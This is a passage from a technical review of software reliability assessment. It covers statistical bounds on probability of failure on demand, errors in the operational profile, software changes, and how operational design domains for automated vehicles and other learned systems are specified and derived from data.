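A few successful tests greatly lower the worst-case probability of failure on demand (PFD), because a system that always fails cannot pass even one. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that the PFD is below 0.0005. The worst-case PFD starts at 0.0105 and drops to 0.00057 after only 50 failure-free demands. The worst case now places the remaining 1% of doubt at a PFD of about 0.02, since a much worse system would probably have failed by then. But the result can never fall below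 0.0005, however many demands the system handles, because the method assigns the expert's 99% confidence to exactly that value. It can fall further only if the expert adds another belief, for instance by giving some probability to the program having no faults.

The expected PFD therefore depends on where the 99% confidence comes from. If it comes from 4,602 failure-free demands and a uniform prior, the expected PFD is about 0.0002, because the test has made very high values extremely unlikely. The figure of 0.011 applies when the confidence is stated without a test to support it.

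A worst-case figure for the next demand is also a poor guide to longer periods. Treating 0.011 as the true PFD would give only a 33% chance of handling 100 demands without failure. An expert who is 99% confident of a PFD below 0.001 can claim almost a 90% chance, because even in the worst case there is a 99% chance that the system fails, on average, only once in 1,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues advise working out the worst case separately for the longer period, and Salako (2025) does this for continued operation without failure in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) covers cases where assessors know how many failures occurred but not of which kinds. The assessors calculate their confidence for every possible combination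 and keep the lowest result.

### Where else confidence could come from

Mechanical engineers often trust a new part before it has a service record, because they can build it to withstand more stress than it will meet, and a part that survives a heavy load will normally survive a lighter one. This reasoning rarely works for software, because its output can change abruptly between two neighbouring inputs, and it tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. Engineers can also improve a trusted design in small steps, but Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that in some large programs with a long history of repairs, the next repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

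Knowledge of the design helps most when the program is simple enough that it might contain no faults. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) explains why this possibility is valuable over a long service life. A probability of failure on demand of 0.001 is good enough for a reactor protection system that faces 60 demands in 30 years, since it gives a 94% chance of no failure. But if a type of airliner makes 3.6 million flights, a failure probability of one in ten million per flight leaves only a 70% chance that none has a failure. If assessors could instead justify 90% confidence that the software had no dangerous faults, the chance of no dangerous failure would be at least 90% over any number of flights.

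Such confidence is hard to justify. Bertolino and Strigini find it plausible for an extensively checked program of a few lines that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. It may also be plausible for one narrow kind of failure that a formal proof rules out. They consider the chance negligible for well-known products such as word processors and large telephone exchanges.

A mathematical proof can cover every input, which tests almost never do. However, people and proof-checking programs make mistakes, and a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. If a proof turns out to be wrong, the failure rate could be anything. Assessors could estimate how much to trust proofs by recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011)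 that nobody was collecting these records.

Assessors might also rely on the developers' past success. If a development method has produced *n* ultra-reliable systems in *n* attempts, and an assessor had no opinion about the method beforehand, the expected probability that the next system will be ultra-reliable is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes it is 11/12, which leaves one chance in 12 that the new system falls short. This calculation is generous because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that all ten earlier systems met the target, which only very extensive use could have shown.

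Aviation has something close to such use. The industry's software standard, DO-178, prescribes how to develop and check software without requiring a failure rate, and Daniels and Tudor argue that nearly 30 years of service show this is enough. In their 2022 reply, Littlewood and Strigini call the flight record of some critical systems extraordinarily impressive. But they say that using it as evidence about a new aircraft would require showing that most earlier systems met the one-in-a-billion target, and did so because they followed the standard. That would give a probability of success for the next aircraft, but they expect it would almost certainly still leave too high a risk of catastrophic failure over the aircraft type's lifetime, though tests and service could then reduce the risk.

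Another approach is to run several versions of a program, each written by a separate team, and use the output that the majority agree on. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, then two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. This extreme reliability depends entirely on the failures being independent.

In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and failed together far too often for their failures to be independent. Separate teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everybody. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis by Hatton, who calculated from the same data that a vote among three versions would still be five to nine times as reliable as a single version. If three versions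 with that average failure rate had failed independently, the vote would have been nearly 500 times as reliable.

Testers cannot easily measure the dependence between very reliable versions, because they would have to observe joint failures, which are rare. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. Testers could run them for 100 years and most likely see no joint failure. If they took this as proof of independence, they would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of several hundred.

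Combining a good process record, diverse versions of the software and a long test without failures supports a stronger claim than any one of them alone, but Littlewood and Strigini judge the gain too small to reach the extreme targets.

### Asking less of the software

Testing is still useful for a system with an extreme reliability target. Bertolino and Strigini argue that even if testers cannot show that software is as good as required, they can show that it is not very bad. Someone who is 99% sure that a program is perfect still knows nothing about how often it would fail if it is not. The first delivered software for the Space Shuttle had a bug with more than a 1% chance of causing a synchronisation error at each start-up. About 300 realistic start-ups would have had a 95% chance of revealing it. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission,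 so a single realistic test would have exposed it.

For some systems, engineers can also lower the reliability target. The protection software at Sizewell B originally needed a PFD of no more than 1 in 10,000, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The plant also had a simpler protection system, built without software, that could shut the reactor down. A review of the whole plant concluded that 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the software, partly because the assessors could claim higher reliability for the simpler system. The later statistical tests supported the new figure with high confidence.

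Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini found their basic message still valid. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a PFD of one in a billion, 100 times lower than the PFD required of Sizewell B's protection system as a whole. Faster computers had also made it feasible to simulate far more demands. Littlewood and Strigini warned that as the number of tests stops being the obstacle, the main doubts become whether the test equipment behaves like the real surroundings and whether the oracle recognises every failure. They also said they had never proposed a fixed limit, though other writers had often credited them with one of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it and the money available for tests.

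### When nobody understands the design

These arguments concern programs that people wrote to a specification. They give even less reason for confidence in a system such as a large language model, whose developers train it on data without writing, or fully understanding, the rules that produce its answers.

Such a system is too complex for assessors to have good reason to think it free of faults, as they might with a few lines of code that compare a reading with a threshold. They cannot prove that it behaves correctly on every input without a formal definition of correct behaviour. The success of earlier systems helps only if the new one resembles them in the ways that affect reliability, and assessors cannot check this if they do not know what those ways are. Running several such systems together may prevent some failures, but assessors cannot assume that the systems fail independently,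 especially if they learned from much the same data.

Assessors are then nearly in the position of Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer and can claim little more than they have tested, but such claims can still be useful. If a system answers in seconds and many copies can run at once, testing 30,000 demands may be feasible, and observing no failures would support a PFD below 1 in 10,000. Judging 30,000 answers correctly may be harder than running the tests. If the oracle misses half of all failures, the same result supports only a PFD below 1 in 5,000.

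## What happens when the profile is wrong or changes

Conclusions from a failure-free test hold only if the test profile matches actual use. Littlewood and Strigini list three ways the two can differ. Assessors may misjudge how people will use the system, or they may simplify that use when they write the test generator. Chance may also give some demands more or fewer tests than their probabilities warrant, and this is the only one of the three differences that a confidence bound allows for.

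### How an error in the profile reaches the PFD

Suppose a program performs two operations, A with a PFD of 0.00001 and B with a PFD of 0.001. The assessors expect B to make up 5% of demands, but in service it makes up 20%.

| Share of B | PFD of the program |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0000595 |
| 20% | 0.80 × 0.00001 + 0.20 × 0.001 = 0.000208 |

The PFD has risen to 3.5 times its expected value, although nobody has changed the code. A claim that the program fails less than once in 10,000 demands would have been true at first but false once B exceeded about 9% of demands.

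Assessors usually don't know which operations fail most, so they need a limit that holds wherever the failures are. The total variation distance between two profiles *P* and *P′* provides one:

**TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − P′(x)|, summed over all demands x.**

This is the share of demands that someone would have to reassign to turn one profile into the other. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two profiles give to any one set of demands. Since the PFD is the probability of one particular set, the demands on which the system fails, it follows that

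**|PFD under P′ − PFD under P| ≤ TV.**

In the example the distance is 0.15, so the PFD can rise by at most 0.15. It would rise that much only if the program failed on every demand that had become more common and on none that had become rarer. The actual rise is about a thousandth of that, because B usually works.

Assessors can tighten the limit if they know that every operation has a PFD between *a* and *b* and that the mix of demands within each operation stays the same. Moving a demand from one operation to another then changes its chance of failure by at most *b* − *a*, so the program's PFD changes by at most TV × (*b* − *a*). In this example, the limit is 0.15 × 0.00099 = 0.0001485, which equals the rise in the table.

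To support a claim of one failure in a million demands, assessors therefore need either to know the profile to within about one part in a million or to have an argument about where failures lie. Such precision is rarely feasible. Even with only two operations, estimating a 20% share with a standard error of one in a million would take 160 billion independent recorded demands, compared with 160,000 for a standard error of one in a thousand. If the assessors could instead show that A and B each had a PFD below one in a million, the mix would not matter. Littlewood and Strigini likewise warn that inaccuracies too small to affect a claim of 1 in 1,000 could seriously undermine a claim of 1 in a million.

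### Demands that no test reaches

The test generator may also leave out some demands altogether, because nobody thought of them or because the simulator cannot produce them. Suppose these demands make up a share *u* of actual use. For all the tests can show, the program fails on every one of them. If it has handled *N* demands from the rest of the profile without failing, the 95% confidence bound on its PFD is roughly

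**u + (1 − u) × 3/N.**

If one demand in 1,000 falls in the untested region, the bound is about 0.002 after 3,000 tests, 0.0011 after 30,000 and 0.001001 after three million. Testing elsewhere can never bring it below 1 in 1,000. To claim a smaller PFD, assessors must test the region, prove that the program works there, or keep such demands from reaching the program. The greater danger is that they don't know the region exists. After three million tests without a failure, they would then claim a PFD of one in a million, when the true figure could be 1,000 times higher.

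### A bound for a different profile

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate what a set of failure-free tests supports when actual use has a different profile. They divide the demands into classes, such as the kinds of incident that might require a reactor to shut down. If class *i* had *n*ᵢ tests and makes up a share *p*ᵢ of actual use, then with 95% confidence

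**PFD ≤ 3 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ.**

A test record with no failures rules out a program that fails often in many classes, but it does not rule out one that fails often in a single class with few tests. The formula gives the bound for the worst case, in which all the failures are in the class with the fewest tests relative to its use. If the tests match the profile, *p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ is 1/*N* for every class, and the bound is the usual 3/*N*.

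In one numerical example, a program passes 3,000 tests in five classes, and then ten percentage points of the operational profile move from class 5 to class 3.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share of use after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% |

The shift raises the 95% bound on the PFD from 0.001 to 0.040 by exact calculation, or to 0.051 by the simple formula. Six clean tests are very weak evidence about class 3, since a program that failed on 39% of class 3 demands would still have a 5% chance of passing all six. With class 3 making up 10.2% of use, those failures alone would give a PFD of 0.102 × 0.39, or about 0.040. An older formula by Ehrenberger gives only 0.0021 for the same case, so anyone who relied on it would claim a PFD about 19 times lower than the tests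 support.

Assessors who expect such shifts can run extra tests in advance. Another 300 tests in class 3 would lower the worst case for a ten-point shift to about 0.0023. The worst case would then come from class 1, which would have only 234 tests if its share rose to 17.8%. With 300 more tests in every class, 1,500 in all, the original bound of 0.001 holds as long as no class gains more than ten points.

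Protecting against rare demands can take far fewer extra tests. Bishop and Povyakalo imagine a plan of 4,600 tests with 50 very infrequent classes. Giving each of these classes at least five tests would add no more than 250 to the plan, and the bound would hold as long as none of them made up more than about one demand in 1,000. Assessors need the most tests when they know nothing about the mix. By the same formula, a bound of 0.001 that holds for every possible mix of five classes takes about 3,000 tests without a failure in each class, or 15,000 altogether.

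All these calculations treat the PFD within a class as fixed. If "refunds" were one class in the accounting program, tests dominated by domestic refunds would give little evidence of how reliable the program would be for a customer who mostly makes foreign ones, however many refunds the testers had tried. Finer classes reduce this problem, but each needs enough tests of its own.

### How much profile errors matter in practice

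These limits describe the worst case, and several researchers have measured how much a wrong profile matters for particular programs. Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, applied several reliability growth models to one software system whose faults they already knew, so they could compare the models' estimates with the system's actual reliability for various operational profiles. Errors in the profile did not greatly affect the models' accuracy, though the effect depended on how accurately the system had been tested.

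Chen, Mathur and Rego, in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, found that the error in reliability estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. They used randomly generated diagrams of program flow in place of real programs, introduced errors into the profile and computed estimates from four reliability growth models. They called for more robust models.

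Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, found that a change of profile can have a small or very large effect, depending on which profile the testers used. He starts with a worst-case bound on a program's failure rate, assuming programmers fix faults as they find them, and adjusts it for how often each segment of code runs in the test and in use. Suppose a program has a main segment and two branches, all equally long, and a test takes one branch 99% of the time. If users then take both branches equally often, the rarely tested branch runs 50 times as often as in the test, and the bound rises 17-fold. If the test had split its runs evenly between the branches, the bound would stay the same whichever branch users preferred.

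Bishop tried this on a program that calculates a reactor's power from sensor readings and decides whether to shut the reactor down. He ran it 10,000 times on each of three kinds of input: readings spread evenly over their range, readings mostly near the extremes, and readings mostly near the middle. The table shows the factor by which the bound changes when the program is tested on one kind of input and used on another.

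| Test inputs | Used on even spread | Used on mostly extreme | Used on mostly middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mostly extreme | 3.2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Mostly middle | 115 | 346 | 1 |

Tests with readings near the middle seldom ran the code that checks for extreme values, and some of that code never ran. To check the theory, Bishop measured how often each of 12 known faults caused a failure under each kind of input. Switching from mostly middle readings to an even spread greatly raised the failure rate, but the rate stayed within the adjusted bound. For another program, which calculates antenna performance, switching between two profiles multiplied the bound by only 1.1 in one direction and 3.8 in the other.

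These results are compatible because the effect of a shift depends on how much failure rates differ between operations. Munson, in *A functional approach to software reliability modeling*, notes that some functions of a program may hardly ever fail while others fail every time they run. A change of profile can greatly alter such a program's failure rate, but it has little effect when all operations fail about equally often. The two studies of reliability growth models also concern programs that still fail during testing, so a small error there does not justify ignoring the profile when claiming one failure in a million. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that some authors expected only small errors in practice, but they thought testers had too little experience to know in advance which approximations were safe.

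A rough profile may still be good enough for improving a program. According to Littlewood and Strigini, Musa found that even approximate profiles led to better reliability than conventional testing. Bishop considered testing all the code more evenly, so that the bound would depend less on the profile. He concluded that this should not replace realistic tests, and recommends supplementing them with tests for the least-used code. Perfectly even testing is rarely possible in real programs, and his theory assumes, among other things, that faults are equally likely in every line of code.

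### When the program changes

The PFD can also change when programmers alter the software. Littlewood and Strigini describe a conservative practice in the nuclear industry, where assessors treat a program as new after any change and restart the evaluation, because a repair might introduce new faults and nobody can put a limit on how often these would cause failures. Bishop and Povyakalo also assume that protection software must go through its whole test again after a correction.

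Frequent updates limit how much evidence a program's running time can provide. If engineers update a control program every week and don't count the running time of earlier versions, a single installation never provides more than a week of failure-free running. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, that gives an observer with no other knowledge only an even chance of another week without failure.

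Assessors could keep some of the old evidence if they knew what the change affected. If a repair altered the program's behaviour only on demands with a total probability of 0.0001 in the profile, it could raise the PFD by at most 0.0001. An upper bound of 0.001 on the PFD would then rise to 0.0011. But the assessors would have to show that the program behaves exactly as before on all other demands, and a fault in one part of a program can corrupt memory that another part uses. Littlewood and Strigini expect clear boundaries between modules to make such effects easier to control.

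A new feature can undermine old evidence even if it works perfectly and doesn't change the rest of the code, because it may change how often people use the other features. Suppose the village shop adds an online store to its accounting program and begins selling abroad. If foreign refunds rise from 0.05% to 1% of demands, the program's PFD rises from 0.0005 to 0.01, even though the refund code is unchanged. In a critical system, a convenience feature could similarly make a dangerous function run more often. Littlewood and Strigini therefore say that even a minor change may sometimes require estimating a new profile and repeating the tests.

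Reusing a module that has worked well elsewhere raises the same problem. Its record is evidence about the new system only if the new system uses the module the same way the old ones did.

### When people's use changes

The way people use software can change while the software stays the same, for instance when a telephone company starts advertising a service that few customers had tried. For industrial plants, engineers can often predict how frequently each function will run. Such forecasts are often wrong for interactive systems, because users find unforeseen uses for them, as they also do with language models.

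Wohlin, in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, explains why the old reliability figure is likely to be too optimistic after usage changes. Testers who follow a profile concentrate on the common operations, so the remaining faults tend to be in rarely used ones, which are used more after the change.

Retesting the whole system for every possible change in the profile would be very expensive, so Wohlin proposes recalculating its reliability instead. Assessors estimate how many faults each part of the program contained before testing and subtract the number found. They also record how long each part takes to run and how likely a fault is to cause a failure when its part runs. They then simulate use under the new profile and record the times between failures.

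In Wohlin's invented example, a telephone system with four services must run for an average of 50 time units between failures. Inspections suggest that it contains 15 faults. Programmers repair seven of them during testing, and the system meets its target under the original profile. The simulation of the new profile then gives times between failures of 10.25, 1, 6.5, 20, 30, 27 and 75.75 units. Since six of the seven are below 50, the testers should look for more faults before the expected change.

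The procedure depends on an estimate of undiscovered faults and on the assumption that they cause failures about as readily as the testers' experience suggests. Wohlin had not yet tried it in practice and left open whether it would predict the reliability that users experience. It is therefore better suited to deciding whether more testing is needed than to certifying a critical system.

Assessors who have measured a separate PFD for each mode of operation can reweight the modes, as they would for a new customer. Even if they don't know the new shares, they can say that the overall PFD lies between the best and worst modes' PFDs, provided that the demands within each mode have not changed.

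All of these corrections require someone to notice that the profile has changed. Littlewood and Strigini advise recording how people use a program in service and comparing this with the test profile. They know of no definitive measure of how accurate a test profile was, even in hindsight, but assessors who find a large difference at least know not to rely on the old figure. Bishop suggests recording how often each segment of code runs in service, so that assessors can recalculate the bound for the actual profile.

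## How an operational design domain is specified

An operational design domain (ODD) can limit how much actual use differs from the test profile, but only if developers, testers and operators can agree on whether a given street at a given time falls inside it.

### From a definition to a taxonomy

DGITM (2022), the French government's directorate for transport, traces the definition of an ODD in SAE's standard J3016 to one that the US Department of Transportation used in 2016. That definition listed road types, speeds, weather and time of day, and allowed for other constraints. SAE also uses ODDs to sort automated vehicles into levels. A level 3 vehicle drives itself within its ODD but may prompt a person to take over. A level 4 vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop, and a level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere.

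J3016 gives only broad examples of the conditions an ODD should cover. A more detailed list came from BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a specification known as PAS 1883. It informed the international standard ISO 34503, which appeared as ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023). BSI withdrew the original specification in March 2025, and BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) is now a guide to applying the ISO standard. Both taxonomies sort conditions into three groups:

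| Group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that stay in one place | Road types, lane markings, surfaces, junctions, tunnels, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, light and connectivity | Wind, rain, snow, fog, daylight, mobile and satellite signals |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Traffic density, pedestrians, animals, ambulances, the vehicle's own speed |

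Traffic lights and opening bridges count as scenery because their location is fixed, even though their state changes.

BSI suggests numerical limits for many attributes. Rain is light below 2.5 mm per hour, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50 and violent up to 100, and anything above that is a cloudburst. Daylight means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1 lux. An ODD may set other limits, but it must state the period and area over which it averages rainfall, because rain at the vehicle can be much heavier than the average.

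An ODD that allows a broad attribute also allows everything under it, so one that simply allows rain also allows cloudbursts. ISO therefore tells developers whose vehicle can handle only light rain to say so explicitly. Attributes can also depend on one another. For example, a vehicle may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A checklist with one line per attribute is easy to fill in but can miss such dependencies, so BSI also shows how to write an ODD as a series of sentences.

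### Defaults and machine-readable formats

No ODD will list every attribute, so it needs a rule for those it omits. A permissive ODD allows them, and a restrictive one forbids them. ASAM, an association of vehicle makers, suppliers and research institutes, gives the example of a blank ODD in its concept paper for OpenODD, a machine-readable format. The blank ODD allows every condition in the taxonomy in permissive mode and none in restrictive mode. If someone forgets to mention snow, a permissive ODD would let the vehicle drive in it, while a restrictive ODD would keep the vehicle parked unnecessarily.

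A restrictive default is therefore safer, but it works only for conditions that the taxonomy can describe. If no attribute covers smoke from a barbecue, a program that compares the listed attributes with current conditions will not flag the smoke.

In one of the two forms that ASAM considered, an ODD works like a database query. It returns true or false for each combination of road, weather, speed and other conditions, depending on whether the combination is inside the ODD. Software can then check whether a test case or a recorded trip lies within the ODD, or find the differences between two versions. ASAM scheduled version 1.0 of OpenODD for release in April 2025. Authors can write an ODD in several formats, including spreadsheets and YAML, a plain-text format for structured data, and convert it between them.

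Such a program needs an exact meaning for every word. In an example from the concept paper, rain is heavy if more than 5 mm falls per hour and the drops are wider than 1 mm. Under BSI's limits, 6 mm per hour is only moderate rain, whatever the drop size. A vehicle whose ODD excludes heavy rain might therefore have to stop under the first definition but be allowed to continue under the second. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) recommends tying every ODD to a single version of its language, so that a later change of definition cannot silently alter what the ODD allows.

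### An ODD for a park shuttle

Suppose a city wants to run a small automated shuttle in a park. A short ODD might read:

- **Default:** restrictive.
- **Area:** a marked two-kilometre loop, shared with other users.
- **Surface:** asphalt or paving slabs, dry or wet.
- **Weather:** rain up to 2.5 mm per hour, averaged over ten minutes, and wind up to 10 m/s.
- **Light:** daylight above 2,000 lux.
- **Other users:** pedestrians, cyclists and animals.
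- **Speed:** up to 15 km/h, or 8 km/h in rain.

The limits leave many cases undecided. One minute of rain at 20 mm per hour followed by nine dry minutes averages 2 mm per hour, so a short downpour is inside the ODD. The wind limit could apply to the average speed or to gusts. The light limit has no specified measuring point, and on a dull day the shuttle might leave its domain under every large tree and re-enter it seconds later. "Pedestrians" covers both a single walker and a crowd leaving a concert. It is unclear whether a wet surface includes wet leaves.

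Two of the rules also conflict. Under ISO's rule for zones, everything inside a named zone is part of the ODD unless it is excluded, so a food stall on the loop would be in the ODD. The restrictive default would leave the stall out because it isn't mentioned. Whoever writes the ODD would have to decide which rule takes precedence.

Published ODDs have similar gaps. BSI reprints one from a trial of automated vehicles in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, both as a checklist and in sentences. The checklist allows standing water and snow in "small depths only" but does not define "small", and the sentence version sets no depth limit for either. Neither version limits the vehicle's speed, although BSI requires speed as an attribute.

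These details affect measured reliability. Suppose the shuttle fails on ten of 10,000 trips, and eight of the failures occur among 100 trips with brief downpours. The assessors estimate a PFD of 0.001 if they count those 100 trips as inside the domain, but only about 0.0002 if they exclude them. Assessors therefore need to decide how to classify such cases before they see the results.

### The domain designed for, tested and met

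The conditions a vehicle meets may differ from those in its ODD. ISO therefore has separate terms for the conditions where a vehicle will operate (the target operational domain) and the conditions around it at a given moment (the current operational domain). The conditions that testers covered are another separate set.

For the shuttle, the three sets could easily differ. Its designers allowed light rain, its testers worked through a dry summer, and in November it encounters both rain and fog. Fog is outside its ODD, so the shuttle should stop, which requires it to detect the fog. It is allowed to operate in light rain, but no test shows that it works there. If 8% of its trips take place in light rain, the summer's tests alone cannot show that its PFD is below 0.08, however many dry trips it completed.

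Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up*, argue that a system that learns from data also has its own domain, the conditions in which it actually works. Nobody writes this domain down, and it may not match the ODD. In one of their examples, a widely used object-recognition program labelled a photograph of street art as a bus. Another is the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car repeatedly reclassified a woman pushing a bicycle and each time lost track of where she was heading.

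The mismatch can arise because people and learned systems use different features to tell scenes apart. People describe a scene with words such as "daylight", "dry" and "pedestrian". A neural network receives an array of numbers from a camera and learns whichever patterns in them helped during training. Two scenes that fit the same description can differ in a pattern that the network relies on. Fog and rain make driving hard for people but do not necessarily affect the network in the same way.

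Suppose the shuttle fails to detect half of the pedestrians who stand in front of a mural, and one in 1,000 pedestrians in the test data stands in front of one. A thousand random tests with pedestrians in dry daylight would have a 61% chance of showing no failure. If the park then puts up a mural by the busiest stop, and a fifth of the pedestrians now stand in front of it, the shuttle will fail to detect one pedestrian in ten. The shuttle is still inside its ODD because none of the listed attributes has changed.

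More attributes and more training data would close some of these gaps, but Ryan and McDermid think the effort may be out of proportion to the benefit and warn of false confidence. They propose examining the trained model to find out where it works, comparing the result with the ODD, and then adding safeguards for dangerous gaps. They would retrain the model only if a gap was serious and there was no better remedy, because a retrained model may have a different domain and engineers would have to examine it again. This is a position paper, and they say they are unsure how feasible the examination would be.

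### Known and unknown hazards

Even inside its ODD, a vehicle can cause harm without any part being broken, for example because its camera cannot tell a white lorry from a bright sky. ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", deals with such cases. It divides scenarios, meaning sequences of events in given surroundings, into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
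|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. They can deal with a known hazard by improving the vehicle or by excluding the scenario from the ODD. If the shuttle brakes too late on wet leaves, its operator can suspend the service until someone sweeps the path. Developers can't specifically exclude an unknown hazard, but a restriction made for another reason may remove it. A shuttle that runs only by day avoids every hazard that occurs only at night, including unknown ones. Developers have to search for the remaining unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and driving. The standard has a process for finding the events that trigger hazardous behaviour, but no explicit support for managing the datasets used to build learned systems (Rabe, 2026).

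### Why the list is never complete

Koopman and Fratrik's *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (2019) gives the most detailed criticism of short ODDs. American guidance from 2017 ended its list of conditions with "other domain constraints", and Koopman and Fratrik tried to list what belongs under "other". Their list includes local driving customs, the age of the map, delays in radio links, countries where stop signs are blue, and temporary traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation. It also includes how often each condition is likely to occur and which rare ones, such as toll booths and police stops, the vehicle must still handle. On this view, an ODD should contain part of the operational profile.

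Operating conditions are one of four lists. Another covers objects and events, such as a bouncing drink can, a funeral procession, a street festival, or the chairs that some residents use to reserve parking spaces. A third covers the vehicle's own manoeuvres, such as merging onto a motorway, and the last covers its faults and limitations, such as squashed insects on a sensor.

Developers have to consider combinations across all four lists. With only 20 entries in each, there would be 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations. According to Koopman and Fratrik, developers must either show that the vehicle can handle a given combination or place that combination outside its domain. They cannot dismiss a combination just because it is unlikely. If 10,000 vehicles each drive ten hours a day, something that happens once in 100,000 hours of driving will happen to one of them every day, on average.

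Koopman and Fratrik call their list "almost certainly incomplete". They add that getting every item right would still not establish safety, because a combination of items can be dangerous even if the vehicle handles each one separately. PAS 1883, published a year later, covers some of the items, including radio links, animals and roadworks, but has no attribute for the age of the map or for local customs.

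ASAM accepts that no taxonomy can list everything on the road, so it calls an ODD complete if it places every attribute of a chosen taxonomy inside or outside the domain. Software can check this and would detect that an author had forgotten snow, but not that the taxonomy itself lacked an attribute for smoke or murals.

### Beyond roads

Taxonomies for roads omit many conditions that affect other machines. Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang found no suitable ODD when they were developing a drone (*Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design*, 2024). The road taxonomies did not cover classes of airspace, weather at different altitudes or collisions with birds. Other researchers had already written separate taxonomies for ships and mines.

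Al-Shareefy and colleagues collected the existing taxonomies, looked for common patterns and added conditions from their own engineering experience. They divide the surroundings into natural and man-made features, and divide each of these into things that move or change, things that stay fixed, and noise or interference. The man-made part also includes information such as satellite navigation signals. The scheme can cover tides, coral reefs and dolphin clicks for an underwater drone, or bridges and radio interference for a car. So far they have developed it in detail only for land and air.

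They also grade environments from A (ideal) to E (extremely challenging) by features such as light, weather and landscape. Ryan and McDermid's objection applies here too, since the conditions that engineers grade as difficult may not be the ones that are difficult for a learned system.

### Deriving the domain from data

For complex systems, experts may be unable to say in advance which combinations of conditions belong together. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives the domain's boundary from records. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measurements, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed. Engineers supply points they know are inside the domain and, if they have any, points they know are outside it.

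The software first merges inside points that are too close together for the instruments to distinguish. It then places a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, around each remaining inside point. The kernel equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. If αᵢ(x) is the value of the *i*-th kernel at a condition *x*, the "affinity" of *x* to the domain is

**α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).**

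For example, if two nearby points contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the others almost nothing, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside if its affinity reaches a threshold. The software sets the widths of the kernels from the typical gap between neighbouring points and makes them narrower around isolated ones. If a known outside point scores too high, the software repeatedly shrinks whichever kernel contributes most to its score. It sets the threshold using held-back inside records, so that at most a chosen share of future inside conditions, such as 10%, will fall below it.

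The resulting boundary can curve, have holes or enclose several separate regions. A simpler method is to draw the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points, but this also encloses any empty space between them. Christensen and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial domains whose true shape they knew. They scored each method by dividing the area shared by the true and derived domains by the total area the two cover. At a threshold of 0.5, the kernel method scored 0.775 on a banana-shaped domain and the hull 0.338. On two separate blobs, the scores were 0.855 and 0.488. On a ring, the hull scored slightly higher than the kernel method, 0.898 against 0.892, although it filled in the hole.

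They then tried the method on two preliminary parts of an aircraft collision avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. They had 622,110 observed states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal, and classified a million test points for each. More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the domain were truly inside, compared with 79% of all test points in the vertical case and 74% in the horizontal. But with the threshold set for 10% false exclusions, the method recognised only 59% of the test points truly inside the domain in the vertical case and 46% in the horizontal. Large parts of the domain contained no observed states. The 10% limit did not prevent this, because it applies only to future conditions that occur in the same proportions as in the records.

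In another test, they removed all the records from one region of the vertical system's domain and treated that region as forbidden. The hull wrongly included 55% of the test points there, and the kernel method included 4.2%. When they gave the kernel method the removed records as examples of points outside the domain, its error fell to 0.55%.

The method tends to place conditions with few or no records outside the domain, and it cannot distinguish dangerous conditions from untried ones. With sparse data, the boundary can also depend heavily on the settings. In a five-dimensional example with a fixed threshold, the overlap with the true domain was at most 0.029 with the default kernel width but reached 0.591 with a narrower one.

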